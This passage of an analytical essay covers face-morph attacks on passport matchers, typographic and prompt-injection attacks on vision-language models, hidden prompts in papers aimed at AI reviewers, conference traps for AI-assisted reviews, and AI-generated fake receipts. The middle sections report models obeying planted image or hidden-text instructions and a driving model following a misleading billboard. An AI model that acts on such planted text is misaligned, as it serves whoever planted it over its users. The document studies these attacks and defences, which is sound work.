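| VGG-Face | 98.95% | 39.7 | 22.0 | 5.5 |
| Gabor | not given | 87.2 | 66.6 | 7.1 |
| ISV | not given | 59.8 | 44.8 | 4.2 |

Sarkar and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on FaceNet and VGG-Face. FaceNet is more accurate, and it accepted more morphs in almost every comparison. (The exception was a set of computer-generated morphs from FERET, of which FaceNet accepted 1.6% and VGG-Face 2.0%.)

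ArcFace fits the pattern on FRLL and FERET, where it falls between the other two networks, but not on FRGC, where it accepted the most morphs of all five. It also accepted fewer morphs than VGG-Face (58.0% against 65.7%) when they came from a proprietary tool that leaves few visible flaws. ArcFace and FaceNet differ in accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which can't explain the gap of more than 20 points in the share of FRLL morphs they accepted.

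The results for the older methods are stronger evidence against the claim. The Gabor matcher accepted more morphs than FaceNet in all three collections, and ISV accepted more than FaceNet on FERET. When the researchers used the morph as the live image and a genuine photograph as the reference, ISV accepted 97.8% of the FRLL morphs and the Gabor matcher accepted all of them.

In the 2022 paper, ISV accepted 3.6% of the FRLL morphs that a neural network had refined to preserve both people's identities, whereas FaceNet accepted 47.2%. Such morphs probably imitate the features that neural networks measure, which ISV, an older method, doesn't use. A matcher's vulnerability thus depends on whether the morph imitates the features it measures, as well as on its accuracy.

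The choice of photographs affected the acceptance rate even more than the choice of matcher. FaceNet accepted 83.3% of the morphs made from FRLL photographs and 6.9% of those made from FRGC photographs. Ibsen and colleagues note that the FRLL reference and test photographs come from the same session and differ only slightly in expression, so there is very little variation to prevent a morph from matching. A passport photograph and a gate camera image taken six years later differ much more.

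Recent matchers remain vulnerable in these easy conditions. In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) tested four matchers on morphs of FRLL faces. At a false match rate of 0.1%, they accepted between 71% and 99% of the morphs, depending on the matcher and the morphing tool. ArcFace accepted 95.6% of the morphs made with the common open-source tool, compared with 59.8% in Sarkar's test. The two teams may have used different versions of ArcFace, but they also set the threshold on different photographs, with Paulo's team using LFW and Sarkar's using FRLL itself. Two laboratories can therefore report very different vulnerability for matchers with the same name and nominal false match rate.

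### Would a matcher that can tell twins apart solve the problem?

A morph is a picture of a third person who doesn't exist. Marriott and colleagues argue that a good enough matcher would recognise this and reject both people who contributed to it. Ngan made a similar point in May 2026. According to Biometric Update, NIST hopes that if developers concentrate on telling twins apart, "the morphing problem may naturally go away". On this view, the paradox occurs only at a middle stage, when matchers separate strangers very well but lookalikes poorly.

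In the invented example, the strong matcher scores the halfway morph 0.5 because it treats the blend as half right. A matcher with finer discrimination might score it 0.2, which would fail even at a threshold of 0.35. Some evidence suggests this is possible. When Sarkar's group made morphs with an image generator that had no information about identity, the results looked more realistic than ordinary morphs, but FaceNet accepted only 5.9% of them on FRLL. The group attributes this to the matchers treating each morph as a new person.

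A border gate also has to recognise people whose appearance has changed. Grother and colleagues present tolerance of such changes as a benefit of modern AI, using two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart as an example. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photographs, while algorithms from 2021 and 2022 matched them strongly. A matcher that rejected every small difference would stop morphs but would also stop many rightful holders of older passports. For the twins approach to work, developers have to train matchers to distinguish changes caused by age and lighting from differences between two similar people. NIST already runs a separate benchmark on twins, but none of the tests discussed here shows that a matcher that does well on that benchmark also rejects morphs.

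A more direct method is to train matchers on morphs. Ibsen and colleagues added a small network to existing matchers and trained it with four kinds of image: a reference photograph, another photograph of the same person, a photograph of a stranger, and a morph that included the person. The training loss for one example is

max{ d(a, p) + m − min[ d(a, n), d(a, x) ], 0 }

where d is the distance between two faces' templates, a is the reference, p the same person, n the stranger, x the morph, and m a margin. The loss reaches zero only when the stranger and the morph are both further from the reference than the second genuine photograph is, by at least the margin. The network therefore learns to treat a morph of Anna as if it were someone other than Anna.

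They trained on one collection and tested on another, with morphing tools they had not used in training. For ArcFace at a false match rate of 0.1%, the training cut the sum of two error rates, morphs accepted and rightful users rejected, from 0.76 to 0.28. The matcher still accepted 27% of morphs and now rejected about 1% of rightful users. At a false match rate of 0.001%, it accepted 6% of morphs but rejected 10% of rightful users. At that setting, the smaller of two ArcFace versions did worse overall with the training than without it.

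Other attempts have faced the same trade-off, including the morph-resistant matcher in NIST's 2022 results. In *MorphGuard*, Medvedev and Gonçalves (2025) changed how a network learns from morphs during its main training. With the miss rate fixed at 1%, their standard network accepted 82% to 89% of morphs, depending on the morphing tool, and their preferred version accepted 80% to 88%. Their network was fairly small and far less accurate than commercial products, so a larger one might benefit more from the change.

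### Morph detection and its false alarms

Organisations can also raise d in the payoff formula by adding a separate morph detector, without changing the matcher. Ngan and Grother divide these detectors into two kinds. A single-photograph detector examines the suspect picture for traces of blending, while a two-photograph detector compares it with a second picture known to be genuine, such as one from the gate's camera.

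Single-photograph detectors often work well on morphs from tools they were trained on and very poorly on others. They also tend to do worse on printed and scanned photographs, which matters because some passport offices still accept paper photographs and scan them. Paulo and colleagues printed and scanned 5,483 morphs and 204 genuine photographs and tested eight detectors trained only on digital files. The average equal error rate, at which a detector misses morphs as often as it flags genuine photographs, rose from 11% to about 42%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best detector went from about 1% to 7%, and one the researchers had built went from 5% to about 78%. The four face matchers accepted the printed morphs about as often as the digital ones. The team used a single printer, so the exact figures may not apply to other equipment, but results on clean digital files clearly don't reliably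 predict performance on scanned photographs.

Two-photograph detectors have made more progress. In 2019, every detector that NIST tested missed all the morphs in a difficult set of 323 made by hand, when set to flag 1% of genuine photographs. Ngan and colleagues report that by November 2022 one two-photograph detector, from the German company secunet, missed only 36% of them, while the next best missed 95%. By May 2026, according to Ngan, one of the leading two-photograph detectors missed roughly 28% of morphs at the same rate of false alarms.

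Suppose a passport office receives a million applications, 100 of which contain morphs, and has a trusted second photograph of every applicant. The number of morphs is invented.

| | Applications | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphs | 100 | 72 | 28 |
| Genuine photographs | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,071 | 989,929 |

Only 72 of the 10,071 flagged photographs, about one in 140, are morphs. For half to be morphs, the detector would have to catch the same 72 while flagging only about one in 14,000 genuine photographs. In 2022 Ngan and colleagues said that limiting false alarms to even one in 1,000 was a new challenge for two-photograph detectors, with a morph miss rate of 100% at that setting.

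The detector's usefulness depends on who handles the alarms. Over 250 working days, it would flag about 40 applications a day, which specialists at a national passport office could check. At a gate, each false alarm delays an honest traveller, and a guard who finds nothing wrong 139 times out of 140 will probably start waving people through. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterwards. Ngan and Grother advise a passport agency to set the threshold so that its reviewers can handle each day's false alarms, even though the detector will then miss more morphs.

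Accurate face recognition can help with those investigations. When someone renews a passport, the office can search its database for faces similar to the new photograph. A genuine photograph should match the applicant's earlier ones very strongly, while a morph should match them less strongly and may also bring up the other contributor. Ngan and Grother say the method depends heavily on the quality of the face recognition algorithm, so greater accuracy here works against the forger. Ngan and colleagues found the method promising for renewals but ineffective for first applications by people not yet in the database. Investigators can also compare scars, moles and ears, or check the traveller's fingerprints if the passport contains them, since offices usually collect fingerprints in person.

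### Taking the photograph under supervision

Passport offices can avoid much of this work through trusted capture, which means not letting applicants supply their own pictures. Ngan and Grother describe keeping morphs out of the system as one of the most effective defences. They mainly recommend live enrolment, in which a trained attendant photographs the applicant in person. To spare applicants a long journey, an office can authorise certified photographers at places such as town halls and post offices. These photographers should send the pictures directly and securely to the office.

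They place less trust in unattended methods. A photo booth can encrypt its pictures and send them straight to the passport office, but someone might hold up a tablet displaying a morph, so the booth also needs presentation attack detection. A secure phone app also needs defences against injected images. Trusted capture therefore makes security depend less on the photograph and more on the equipment and people that produce it, which an office can better control.

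Biometric Update reported in 2020 that Germany had passed legislation to stop applicants submitting uncontrolled or printed photographs. Paulo and colleagues' results suggest that excluding printed photographs would help detectors even without live enrolment. In 2022, Ngan and colleagues listed Norway, Sweden and Germany as examples of live enrolment, giving 2025 as the date for Germany. EU Regulation 2019/1157 recommends that member states consider live enrolment for identity cards, but Ibsen and colleagues found in 2024 that only a few had adopted it.

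Requiring live enrolment can't by itself protect a country's border, because its gates also have to accept passports from countries where applicants still supply their own photographs. Morphs already in passports also remain usable until those passports expire. However, Ngan and Grother suggest that a gate could reduce false alarms by skipping morph detection for passports from countries known to take photographs under supervision.

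The chip in a modern passport doesn't solve the problem either. It stores a digital copy of the photograph, of better quality than the printed one, and the gate compares this copy with its camera image. The issuing country digitally signs the chip's data, so the gate can verify that this country issued the data and that nobody has changed them since. A morph enters the process before the country signs, so the signature on a morphed passport is valid and the gate correctly accepts the passport as genuine. Ngan and Grother call such documents "fraudulently obtained genuine". The signature protects against a different fraud, in which someone replaces the photograph on the chip after the country issues the passport.

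## Written text in images and hidden text in documents

Learning to read exposes a system to false text. A word on a piece of paper may be enough to mislead it, whereas a forger has to copy or blend a face to mislead a face matcher. Software can even read text that people can't see, because a document file may contain words that don't show on the page.

### How a written word becomes evidence about an object

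OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that links pictures to descriptions, in January 2021. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for a caption. Training adjusts both networks until a picture's numbers are closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi", and the model picks the closest match.

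Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. A photograph of a bakery may show the word "bakery" above the door, and a model that can read the sign can identify the bakery more easily than one that must rely on the loaves in the window. Training therefore rewards the model for treating written words as evidence of what a picture shows, and does little to teach it to distinguish an object from a label with that object's name on it.

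Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described single units in CLIP that respond to a concept in any form. OpenAI explained that one responds to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and CLIP classified a poodle as a piggy bank when the researchers added dollar signs to its picture. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod. OpenAI called these manipulations "typographic attacks" and noted that they require only pen and paper.

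Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, located the parts of CLIP-type models that read text in images. They pasted the name of a wrong object onto each picture and checked at every layer whether a simple classifier could recover the word from the model's internal summary of the image. The classifier did badly in the early layers, but by the last layer it was right more than 99% of the time for every model they tried. Its accuracy rose just after a few attention heads that concentrated on text. Attention heads are components that copy information from parts of the image into the summary. Misleading words had less effect when the researchers directed these heads' attention away from the picture, and more effect when they directed more of it to the picture. The images and the rest of the model stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the ability to read text is what lets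 misleading words affect the model.

Switching off at most about a tenth of the attention heads raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on pictures of common objects with wrong labels written on them, and lowered it by less than one point on ordinary pictures. Hufe and his co-authors recommend the resulting "dyslexic" models for uses in which the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading, and they tried the method on a model that diagnoses skin lesions. The method doesn't suit a receipt scanner, which has to read text.

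### Sticky notes in 1,162 photographs

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, such as "knife" and "no left turn". For comparison, they made a second version of each photograph with the writing painted over. Each model had to choose between the object and the word on the note, so guessing would score 50%.

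Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy was 26 points lower on average when the writing was visible. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a few of these models and for four assistants that combine an image encoder with a language model. The models in the first three rows have the same architecture but different training data.

| Model | Writing painted over | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, small training set | 72.7 | 74.3 |
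| ViT-B-32, medium training set | 89.8 | 90.6 |
| ViT-B-32, very large training set | 98.9 | 79.3 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

The notes didn't lower the scores of the two weaker ViT-B-32 models. The strongest scored nine points higher than the medium one on the painted-over photographs and eleven points lower on the others. Reach predicts this pattern, although Westerhoff and colleagues didn't test whether the weaker models could read the notes. Two other results also fit this explanation. Models that divide the image into smaller patches, and so take in finer detail, were generally easier to mislead, and larger notes misled models more often.

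OpenAI's original CLIP chose the word over the object in about two-thirds of the photographs. This weakness may have spread to later models whose training data was selected by a CLIP model, because a model that relies on written words will probably favour pictures with the caption written in them. Among models with the same architecture, one trained on pictures and captions that an OpenAI CLIP model had selected as good matches scored 71%, while one trained on the unfiltered collection scored 89%.

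Accuracy and vulnerability stop rising together when the system includes a strong language model. The LLaVA assistants in the table all use the OpenAI encoder that scored 34%, yet the version with the largest language component reached 85%. Related LLaVA models also read better with a larger language component. On a test of questions about text in photographs, the 34-billion-parameter version scored 69.3% and a 7-billion version scored 63.8%. A capable language model can presumably distinguish the word "taxi" on a note from the clock the question is about. But the two LLaVA versions differ in more than size, and Google's Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion parameters than with 4 billion before improving sharply at 27 billion.

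GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both more than a year old, lost only three and eight points, respectively. The most capable systems had nearly solved the problem on this test while keeping the ability to read. Smaller systems still need help, but Westerhoff and colleagues found that warning assistants about typographic attacks made little difference. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with a more robust one lowered its score from 55% to 45%. Changes inside the encoder look more promising. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that many current assistants still use CLIP encoders, and that adjusting the parts responsible for the vulnerability, without retraining, substantially improved answers about images with misleading text. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), an encoder built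 to take instructions became significantly more accurate when told to ignore text. This may work better than warning the assistant because the encoder receives the instruction before it has mixed the word into its description of the picture.

### Reading an instruction and obeying it

Text in an image can act as false evidence, like a word on a sticky note, but it can also tell the model what to do. In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) added a written instruction to 500 images, telling the model to drop the user's question and perform another task. GPT-4V performed the new task correctly in 15.8% of cases and Gemini in 6.6%, while three weaker models did so in 0.6% to 1.8%. Across the five models, the attack's success rate correlated at 0.861 with accuracy on a separate reading test.

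That is the most direct comparison of reading and susceptibility, but it is weak evidence. With five models, a correlation must exceed 0.878 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test also counted an attack as successful only if the model completed the new task correctly, so less capable models scored lower for reasons unrelated to reading.

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, tested newer models in several sizes. Each image contained a sentence telling the model to answer with a particular word. When that word was harmless, Qwen 2.5-VL followed the instruction in 0.3% of cases at 7 billion parameters and 90% at 72 billion. LLaVA's rate rose from zero at 34 billion to 69% at 72 billion, but InternVL 2.5's fell from 26% at 38 billion to 2% at 78 billion. Even when they didn't follow the instruction,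 the smaller models could usually read it well enough to copy it out when asked.

The r in the payoff formula, the chance that the system reads the content as the forger intends, therefore needs two parts when the content is an instruction:

r = p q

where p is the chance that the model reads the text and q the chance that it acts on text it has read. Suppose that an older model reads half the instructions it meets and obeys 40% of those, so r is 0.2. A newer one that reads 95% and obeys 2% has an r of 0.019, which makes it about ten times safer despite reading nearly twice as much. Some of the models Kimura tested read poorly, so p may have held r down. Most of Cheng's models read well, and the differences between them came mainly from q.

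This also explains how GPT-4o could do well with sticky notes and still give the attacker's word in 60% of Cheng's tests. Single words had little effect in those tests too. Asking GPT-4o to ignore text in the image cut the rate to 12%, but Qwen's largest model still gave the attacker's word in 42% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 50%.

### Signs on the road

A car or robot can't protect itself by ignoring all text, because some of it is there to keep people safe. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives examples from a simulated driving task in which a model planned a vehicle's next action from six camera views. The researchers edited photographs of real streets. In one scene, the passenger told the car to drive ahead, but the model turned right because an advertising billboard showed a right-turn arrow. In another, it drove past a "Road Closed" sign.

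The model thus made two opposite mistakes, following text it should have ignored and missing text it should have followed. Making it more or less responsive to text in general would fix one mistake and worsen the other. The researchers instead added a step that judges whether a text is relevant to the task and fits the rest of the scene. The system then drove past the billboard and stopped at the closed road. When choosing a landing site, it also rejected a misleading text after checking whether people were visibly present. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method fails. They do show that better perception can help defend a system, since it can compare a sign with its surroundings only if it perceives the surroundings accurately.

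### Instructions to AI reviewers

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The text was white or extremely small, so a reader would miss it, although Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* shows that selecting white text with the cursor reveals it. Programs that extract text from a PDF generally do so regardless of its colour or size.

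Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers with hidden prompts. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers or in published papers, but regards 18 as a minimum. Authors could hide text in the version they send for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly, so a public search would miss it.

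The authors disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. An associate professor at KAIST in South Korea told Nikkei Asia that the text was inappropriate and that the team would withdraw its paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a check on "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules. Lin answers that all these instructions served the authors, whereas a genuine trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author. Lin also notes that many of the texts were nearly identical, which suggests that some authors copied others. Lin calls hiding such text a questionable research practice but does not assume an intent to deceive.

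Elsevier banned peer reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed some use and 22% gave no guidance. Where AI is banned, hidden text can affect a review only if the reviewer breaks the rule. The exposure grows when a conference adopts AI officially, as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence did for its 2026 meeting, where every paper received an AI review in addition to the human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores and left the decision to people, which limits what an author could gain by manipulating one.

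Controlled tests disagree on how much hidden instructions help a paper. In a 2024 experiment that Lin cites, they raised the average AI score from 5.34 to 7.99. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that they raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses mentioned in several review systems. But when *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the instructions found in real preprints, the model still listed weaknesses, and it gave a very high rating with or without the instruction. Lin saw no effect when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. The forger's gain therefore depends on how harsh the AI review would otherwise have been, and it is small if the model already rates every paper highly.

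Evidence on job applications is thinner. Lin says applicants have hidden white text in résumés to deceive automated screening, and Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls the preprint cases an obvious extension of that trick. Neither source counts such résumés or shows that the text got anyone an interview.

### Conference organisers hide text of their own

ICML's organisers confirm that they hid text in every paper submitted for the 2026 conference. ICML had let reviewers and authors state which of two policies they wanted, one that banned AI and one that allowed limited help. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how they enforced the ban:

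1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, asking any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the two phrases, and a person checked every match.

The organisers found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI broke that agreement in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. Of these reviewers, 398 were authors whose own submissions had put them forward to review other people's work. The organisers rejected those submissions, which came to 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. They had first attributed the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, but later corrected this.

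The chance of picking any given pair of phrases is below one in ten billion, and the organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They expect to have missed many violations, because a reviewer could remove the hidden text or rewrite the AI's answer. The method mainly caught reviewers who pasted a paper into an AI tool and copied its answer.

Shortly before the submission deadline, most of the models tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, so leading models in early 2026 still acted on text that their users couldn't see. The result doesn't show that they would have praised a bad paper on request as often, since a model has less reason to resist using two harmless phrases than to reverse its judgement.

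NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid text in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that a reviewer, Sören Auer, converted a PDF to a Word document and saw the hidden instructions. He assumed the authors had planted them and rejected the paper, but withdrew his objection after finding similar text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise individual papers. Auer argued that such traps treat reviewers as suspects, while Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said researchers overwhelmingly supported that effort.

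Auer's mistake shows that detecting hidden text in a file doesn't reveal who put it there. Proof that the file came from the conference wouldn't have cleared the authors, because the conference would have passed on any hidden text they had added along with its own.

### Showing the machine only what a person sees

One remedy is to have the model read an image of each page, where white text on a white background is invisible. Lin suggests that journals compare the text extracted from the file with the text that OCR finds on the visible page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) explains that both texts matter because a detector that examines only the file's text may miss instructions in the page image, and one that relies only on OCR may miss text hidden in the file.

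*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether page images also weaken instructions that a person could see. Six models read the same 191 documents as text and as images, each with a planted instruction, such as to add a marker after the answer. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of cases in which each model added the marker. The last two show the percentage of its answer quality that each model kept when it read images instead of text, using documents with no planted instruction. Values above 100 mean that the answers improved.

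| Model | Obeyed, text | Obeyed, images | Quality kept, original questions | Quality kept, questions combining two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 5.0 | 98.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 47.3 | 99.8 | 100.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 | 4.5 | 99.5 | 101.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 | 0.6 | 93.3 | 96.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 101.6 | 102.6 |

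Most of these models lose little accuracy, but Qwen lost more than a third of its answer quality on questions that required it to combine two passages. The protection also depends on the planted instruction. When the instruction was to replace the answer with a fixed phrase, Qwen followed it in 99% of cases from text and 78% from images. When attackers had eight attempts per document on the marker task, they succeeded against Qwen nearly as often with images as with text, but this was not true for GPT-5-nano. Haiku 5.5 rarely followed planted instructions even from text, so training a model to recognise whose instructions it should follow can protect it as much as changing the format.

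Poor reading only partly explains why the models obeyed instructions less often in images than in text. On a subset of the documents, Gemini could copy 91% of the marker instructions it saw in images but obeyed only 38%. In another comparison, Qwen obeyed instructions in 71% of cases when given the original text and in 1% when given page images. When the researchers ran OCR on those images and gave Qwen the resulting text, errors included, the rate rose to 42%. An organisation that converts pages to images and then back to text would therefore remove invisible words but lose much of the protection against visible instructions.

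Making the text easier to read still makes the attack more effective. With Qwen and the fixed-phrase instruction unchanged, enlarging the type and raising the image resolution each increased obedience by more than 25 points. Using coarse images to prevent this also lowers Qwen's score on ordinary questions, from 48.7 at the default setting to 42.2 at the coarsest.

A page image also only approximates what a person sees. Cheng and colleagues found that most models could read text in images even when it was so close to the background colour that people would hardly notice it. As models learn to distinguish fainter marks, they will be able to read more text that people can't see. An organisation could filter out faint text before the page reaches the model, but this would also remove faded stamps and pale grey footnotes.

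Some hidden text exists for good reasons. Scanned documents often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable and lets screen readers read them aloud to blind people, and many files include hidden descriptions of figures. A system that works only from page images loses those descriptions, and a check that rejects every file whose text differs from the visible page would penalise authors who provide them. With traps like ICML's, a screen reader might read the planted instruction aloud to a blind reviewer who has never used AI for a review.

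No rendering method protects against persuasive text that human readers can also see. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an experiment in which rewriting the visible text of papers, without changing their scientific content, raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points.

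## Invented receipts and automated expense approval

An invented receipt lists a purchase in ordinary print, with no hidden text or instructions to the software. The expense system pays because companies set it up to pay claims that come with a plausible receipt. Firms that sell expense software have caught many more AI-generated receipts since March 2025. The increase is consistent with receipts becoming easier to forge, but it offers little evidence that the software's improved ability to read receipts helped the forgers.

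### From photograph to payment

According to Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, AppZen's software reads each receipt, compares the claim with company policy and outside data, and gives it a risk score. It approves low-risk claims automatically and sends only the exceptions to people. The table follows the fake $84.60 lunch receipt through a system like this, with an invented limit of $100 for automatic approval.

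| Step | What the software does | Result for the fake lunch | Does it check origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Reads the restaurant, date, items, tax and total | Reads everything correctly | No |
| Arithmetic and completeness | Adds up the items and looks for a tax number | Finds no fault | No |
| Policy | Checks the category, the spending limit and earlier claims | Allows the claim | No |
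| Outside facts | Looks up the restaurant and what it sells | Finds a real restaurant | No |
| Image analysis | Looks for traces of editing or of an image generator | Depends on the detector | Indirectly |
| Card matching, if the company has the data | Looks for a payment of $84.60 on 12 March | Finds no payment | Yes |
| Routing | Approves claims under $100 that have no flags | Pays, unless image analysis or card matching raised a flag | No |

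The content checks do catch careless forgeries. AppZen describes a receipt listing a $65 omelette, and another for a buffet at a restaurant that doesn't serve one. It also found the same host's name, "G-O-M", on receipts from several claims. But such checks can't distinguish a real lunch from an invented one with normal prices.

A person reviews claims that are above the limit or have been flagged. The reviewer usually sees the same picture the automated system saw, and can find out where it came from only by asking the restaurant or checking a payment record.

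### AppZen's count of the fakes it caught

In June 2026, *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reported that AI had become the most common way to fake a receipt, ahead of templates from dubious websites. AppZen found no AI-generated receipts among the fakes it flagged in March 2025, but by mid-May 2026 they made up 70.8%. They first outnumbered template fakes in April 2026, according to *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls* (Corbeels, 2026).

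The figure for September 2025 is less certain. ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025) and Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts* both report a share of about 14%, which AppZen gave to the Financial Times. But The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it’s AI vs AI* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted early that September, reports that AppZen put the share at about 30%. The company may have counted different things each time.

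AppZen counted 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, with claims worth $148,143. That is about two receipts and $199 per employee. The AI-generated receipts averaged $100.71 each, compared with $182 for template fakes. *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Drive Most Expense Fraud* (Thrift, 2026) gives a median of $32 for the AI-generated ones, so a few large claims pull the average up. One telecom employee claimed $12,900 with 11 receipts, nearly 9% of the total. One Fortune 10 company accounted for 340 of the receipts.

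AppZen's co-founder, Kunal Verma, gives no figures for the approval limits that he thinks forgers are trying to stay under. At least half of the fakes would have passed under a limit of $50, while the average one would have been slightly over a limit of $100. But plenty of genuine lunches and taxi rides cost $32, so small amounts alone are weak evidence that forgers are aiming for a limit. A better test would compare companies with different limits. If forgers aim for automatic approval, their claims should cluster just below each company's limit, whether that is $50 or $100. AppZen's records might be enough to check this.

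The 70.8% is a share of the fakes AppZen caught, although a PYMNTS headline called it 71% of expense fraud. That share could have risen without any increase in the total number of fakes if forgers only switched from templates to AI. If AI-generated fakes were instead added to an unchanged number of older-style ones, every 100 fakes would have become about 342. By September 2025 AppZen was catching about 30% more fraudulent receipts than in May 2024, so there had been some growth. Verma told Treasury News Network that fakes are still an "extremely small percentage" of all receipts.

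AppZen, which sells fraud detection, changed its detector while it was counting AI-generated receipts. The count begins at about the time ChatGPT started generating realistic images, in late March 2025. According to The Star, AppZen already had tools for flagging AI-generated receipts, but started building a new one for chatbot images once its chief executive saw how easy they were to make. Better detection could therefore explain part of the later rise.

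Other companies report very different rates. Expensify detects hundreds of AI-generated receipts a month among the millions it processes, or roughly one in 10,000. SAP Concur's auditing tool flagged about one in 100 as potentially AI-generated. Some of those flagged receipts were probably genuine, which may account for much of the gap.

### What workers told Emburse

Surveys can detect fake receipts that software missed. In May 2026, Atomik Research surveyed 1,000 workers in the United States and 1,000 in the United Kingdom online for Emburse, which sells expense software. In Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026), 40% of the Americans said they had used AI to generate a fake receipt: 19% to invent a purchase, 15% to inflate one and 6% to replace a lost receipt. Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026)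 reports 29% for the British and 34% overall, but describes the 19% of Americans as people who obtained more money than they had spent.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with AppZen's, which come to about four employees per company. Two things could explain some of the gap: most forgers may escape detection, and the survey asked whether people had ever forged a receipt, while AppZen counted over about a year. But the survey may also overstate the practice. Nearly one respondent in ten claimed to have built their own AI tool to make fake receipts, which seems high for a general sample of employees. Emburse's margin of error of three percentage points covers only chance variation in who took part, not errors from people who misread a question or answered carelessly.

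### Cheaper forging and automatic approval

Forging became easier, which explains the timing well. Schneier, in *Faking Receipts with AI*, recalls that a fake receipt once required special paper and printers, and later some artistic skill. Template websites had already made forging easy before AI. AppZen says the four largest produced more than 3.5 million fake receipts in six months, though it doesn't say how many were submitted to an employer. AI then removed most of the remaining effort, so c in the payoff formula fell almost to zero and even a $32 claim became worth forging. The drop in the average fake from $182 to about $100 is what one would expect from that alone, even if no forger thought about approval limits.

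Better reading would make fraud easier only through a longer chain of causes. Extraction would have to become more accurate, companies would have to respond by reviewing fewer claims, and forgers would have to notice. Reuters' *Expense report of the future reduces fraud and headaches*, which predates the AI-generated receipts by several years, partly supports the second step. It describes an AppZen product that cleared faultless reports almost instantly and sent the rest to human auditors. One customer, Portola Pharmaceuticals, had cut the number of reports needing review by a third. However, the product also checked receipts against rules and scored their risk, so the reduction can't be credited to reading accuracy. AppZen's figures for fake receipts don't show how many claims its customers approved automatically before and after their software improved.

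The Reuters article is also evidence that more accurate reading software didn't cause the recent rise. Companies were already using automatic approval years before March 2025, and forgers had clean, legible templates throughout, so a typed receipt could get through without any improvement in the software in 2025.

Automation also didn't always replace careful human checks. AppZen describes companies that inspect only 20% of expenses. Software that reads every claim checks the content of more claims than such a company did before, but it could still make matters worse if managers treat its approval as proof of the purchase. Accounting Today reports that more than half of chief financial officers expect AI to catch more errors and potential fraud than their own teams if they use it to automate approvals. That is a sign of growing reliance, but the survey covered expectations and didn't measure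 how many checks anyone had dropped.

A company could test for this effect in its own claims by recording its extraction error rate, its approval limit and the share of claims paid without review, before and after a software upgrade, and then auditing a random sample of paid claims against payment records. If the upgrade led managers to raise the limit and more false claims got through, the improved accuracy would have contributed by making managers rely more on the software.

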